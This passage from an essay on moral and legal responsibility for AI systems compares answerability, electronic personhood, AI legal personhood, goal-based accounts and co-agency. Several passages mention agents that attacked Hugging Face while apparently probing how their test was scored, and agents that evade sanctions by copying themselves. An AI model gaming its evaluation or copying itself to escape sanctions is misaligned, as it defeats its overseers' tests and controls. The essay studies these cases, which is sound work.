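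Carol will usually owe the cyclist more than an apology, because an apology alone does not tell him whether she was careful, though Kiener allows that it is sometimes enough. Kiener thinks she can answer him even if she cannot say why the network made the car speed up, because answering does not require a detailed technical report. She can still give her reasons for releasing a system she could not fully explain, and the cyclist has a right to hear them.

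Goetze's comparison with parents adds a practical duty. If Carol still works on the car, she should help find the anomaly and make sure other owners hear about it.

The engineer owes the cyclist a personal answer because her work contributed to his injury. She does not owe one to everyone who is curious. She also does not owe the cyclist money, since Kiener distinguishes answerability from strict legal liability, which falls on the manufacturer. Her company and the regulators who approved such cars should answer questions about whether the cars belong on the road.

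Lawyers might advise Carol to say nothing. Under California's Evidence Code, a victim cannot use an expression of sympathy after an accident to prove liability in a civil case, but statements of fault are not protected. Carol could therefore safely say she is sorry, but explaining what went wrong would be risky. If the company accepted liability early, as the maker of IDx-DR does for its software's performance, she could speak more freely.

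### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider a long-term legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Much as Matthias had, the Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they resemble simple tools, and that existing rules might then fail to identify who should pay. The resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options.

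In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that science fiction had distorted its view of them. They also argued that no existing legal status would fit. A robot with the status of a natural person would have human rights, a company has people behind it who represent and direct it, and a trust needs a human trustee.

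The objection about abilities is weaker now than in 2018, because AI agents can do much that robots could not do then. The legal objection is stronger. A robot owns nothing until someone gives it money, and if its maker or owner has to provide that money, compulsory insurance would compensate the victim just as well. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

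### An agent without an owner

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and two colleagues at Google DeepMind revive the idea of legal personhood for AI without asking whether AI systems are conscious or rational. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. An AI system could then make contracts and face sanctions without having the right to vote.

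Some proposals for AI personhood take their model from maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim, whether or not anyone believes the ship is conscious. Legal personhood can also protect an entity. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person so that people would have duties of guardianship towards it.

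The hardest case that Leibo and colleagues consider is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, runs for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. A rule that every agent must have a human owner would not help if the owner is dead or untraceable. They would let a court seize the agent's money, cut off its access to networks, or cancel a registration that it needs to do business.

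An agent could evade these sanctions by copying itself and returning under a new name. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this:

- In an *individualist* system, each agent has a permanent identity and a deposit, which it loses if it breaks the rules.
- In a *relational* system, an agent may operate only with approved supervisors and within an organisation. If it does harm, its supervisors may face more monitoring, and its organisation may lose some of its reputation.

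In both systems, the companies that provide the underlying language models would check an agent's credentials. This would not work for models that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

The comparison with ships is also weaker than it seems, because a ship can be sold to compensate the victim, while a copy of a program may be worth nothing. In that case the victim gets only what is in the agent's account. Compensation would then depend mostly on the deposit, which somebody has to pay before the accident.

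It is also unclear whether sanctions would deter an agent. Goetze compares blaming a computer to the Persian king Xerxes whipping the sea, and retraining a model to retraining a dangerous dog. Leibo and colleagues could reply that shutting down or retraining a harmful agent protects people even if it isn't really punishment. That is a good reason to let courts order these measures, but courts could have the same power over property.

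### Personhood as a shield

The main worry about personhood is that makers and owners could use it to avoid responsibility. Leibo and colleagues mention the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that an owner gave a slave for doing business. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. They suggest a digital version, in which an agent must have registered capital or insurance.

Suppose the law required a fund of €50,000 and limited the owner's liability to that amount. If the agent caused €400,000 of damage, its victims would lose €350,000 while the owner kept the earlier profits. Leibo and colleagues do not want this result, since they criticise arrangements in which owners benefit while others bear the risk. Legislators could avoid it by requiring the fund without limiting liability.

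Legal personhood for AI agents would have added little after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was easy to find and a court would have had to decide which of about 700 agents to sanction. Personhood is therefore best used as a last resort for agents that nobody owns.

Legal personhood could also obscure human responsibility if people blamed the agent and stopped asking who built or deployed it. The seriousness of this risk depends on the terms of personhood. A register that names a human supervisor for every agent would make the responsible people easier to find, while a limit on liability would give them a reason to use an agent to shield themselves.

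### Whose goals the machine pursues

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa gives a philosophical argument for holding people answerable for AI systems. Popa grants that some of these systems have minimal agency, because they are distinct from their surroundings, act by themselves, and follow a goal or norm. An animal's goals, such as survival, come from its biology, but people set an AI system's goals when they design it. The system may then set its own sub-goals. Popa concludes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, and that people should judge their behaviour by the goals their designers gave them and by other norms they should not undermine.

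Popa applies this to two of Matthias's examples. When the Mars vehicle falls into a hole, it fails at its goal of exploring the planet, and its designers should consider better sensors or a second machine to help it out. A toy robot that injures a child may achieve its goal of entertaining, but it violates the norm of safety. The second example is close to Vaesen's point that people expect more from an artefact than its function. The approach also works for opaque systems, since designers can state and defend their goals even if nobody can follow the network's calculations.

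The agents that attacked Hugging Face are hard for Popa to explain. They seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, a goal that nobody at OpenAI gave them. Popa could call this a sub-goal of getting a high score, but pursuing it defeated the purpose of the test. OpenAI has to answer for what the agents did because it chose the training and ran the test, not because the goal was its own.

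Popa also agrees with Matthias that it is wrong to blame people for things they did not fully control. The argument therefore identifies who owes an explanation, not who deserves blame. It helps little when an agent has outlived its owner, because the person who chose its goals may no longer be there to explain them.

### Responsibility produced jointly

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, reject the search for a single bearer of responsibility. They argue that people and machines produce responsible action together, which they call "co-agency". Their example draws on two research projects about sensors in psychotherapy. Noah, a boy who learned to wash his hands during the COVID-19 pandemic, now washes them compulsively. A smart wristband measures his heart rate variability and skin conductance, and gently signals him when his stress rises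 so that he can use what he has learned in therapy.

The wristband influences Noah, and his data may change how it works. His therapists rely on measurements they only partly understand, and his family adapts to both the disorder and the device. Kropp and Renner warn that in such a network everyone may assume somebody else is responsible. They propose seven guidelines to prevent this. For example, designs should remain open to revision, and developers should keep checking their models and calibrations. Therapists should also be able to assess a patient without the sensor data.

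This account explains well how the treatment works, but it is less useful if the wristband makes Noah worse. His parents cannot demand an explanation from a network. Kropp and Renner write that responsibility does not belong to separate actors, yet they expect therapists to remain accountable for their patients' well-being. They add that people cannot readily delegate responsibility to AI, because people decide to introduce it. Holding therapists accountable helps the parents more than the general theory does, and it fits Kiener's view that several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

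In an accident like Carol's, the proposals would offer different things to the victim, the engineer and the public:

| Proposal | Victim | Engineer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict moral answerability | A right to explanations, possibly from many people | A duty to answer, without blame unless she was at fault | Better knowledge of how accidents happen, if the answers become public |
| Moral entanglement | An apology and practical help | A duty to help put things right, and some credit when the system does good | Engineers who stand behind their work, though professional bodies can do little to enforce this |
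| A redesigned concept of responsibility | Someone to turn to even if nobody had full control | A clearer role, but a risk of blame without fault | More trust in useful machines |
| Legal personhood for AI | Compensation, if the AI has money or insurance | Less exposure to claims, if the law limits liability | A way to stop agents that nobody owns |
| Responsibility traced to human goals | People to question about the design | A duty to justify the goals she chose | Stated goals that regulators can check |
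| Co-agency | Little, unless a particular person agrees to answer | A shared duty to look for problems early | Safer design before anyone gets hurt |
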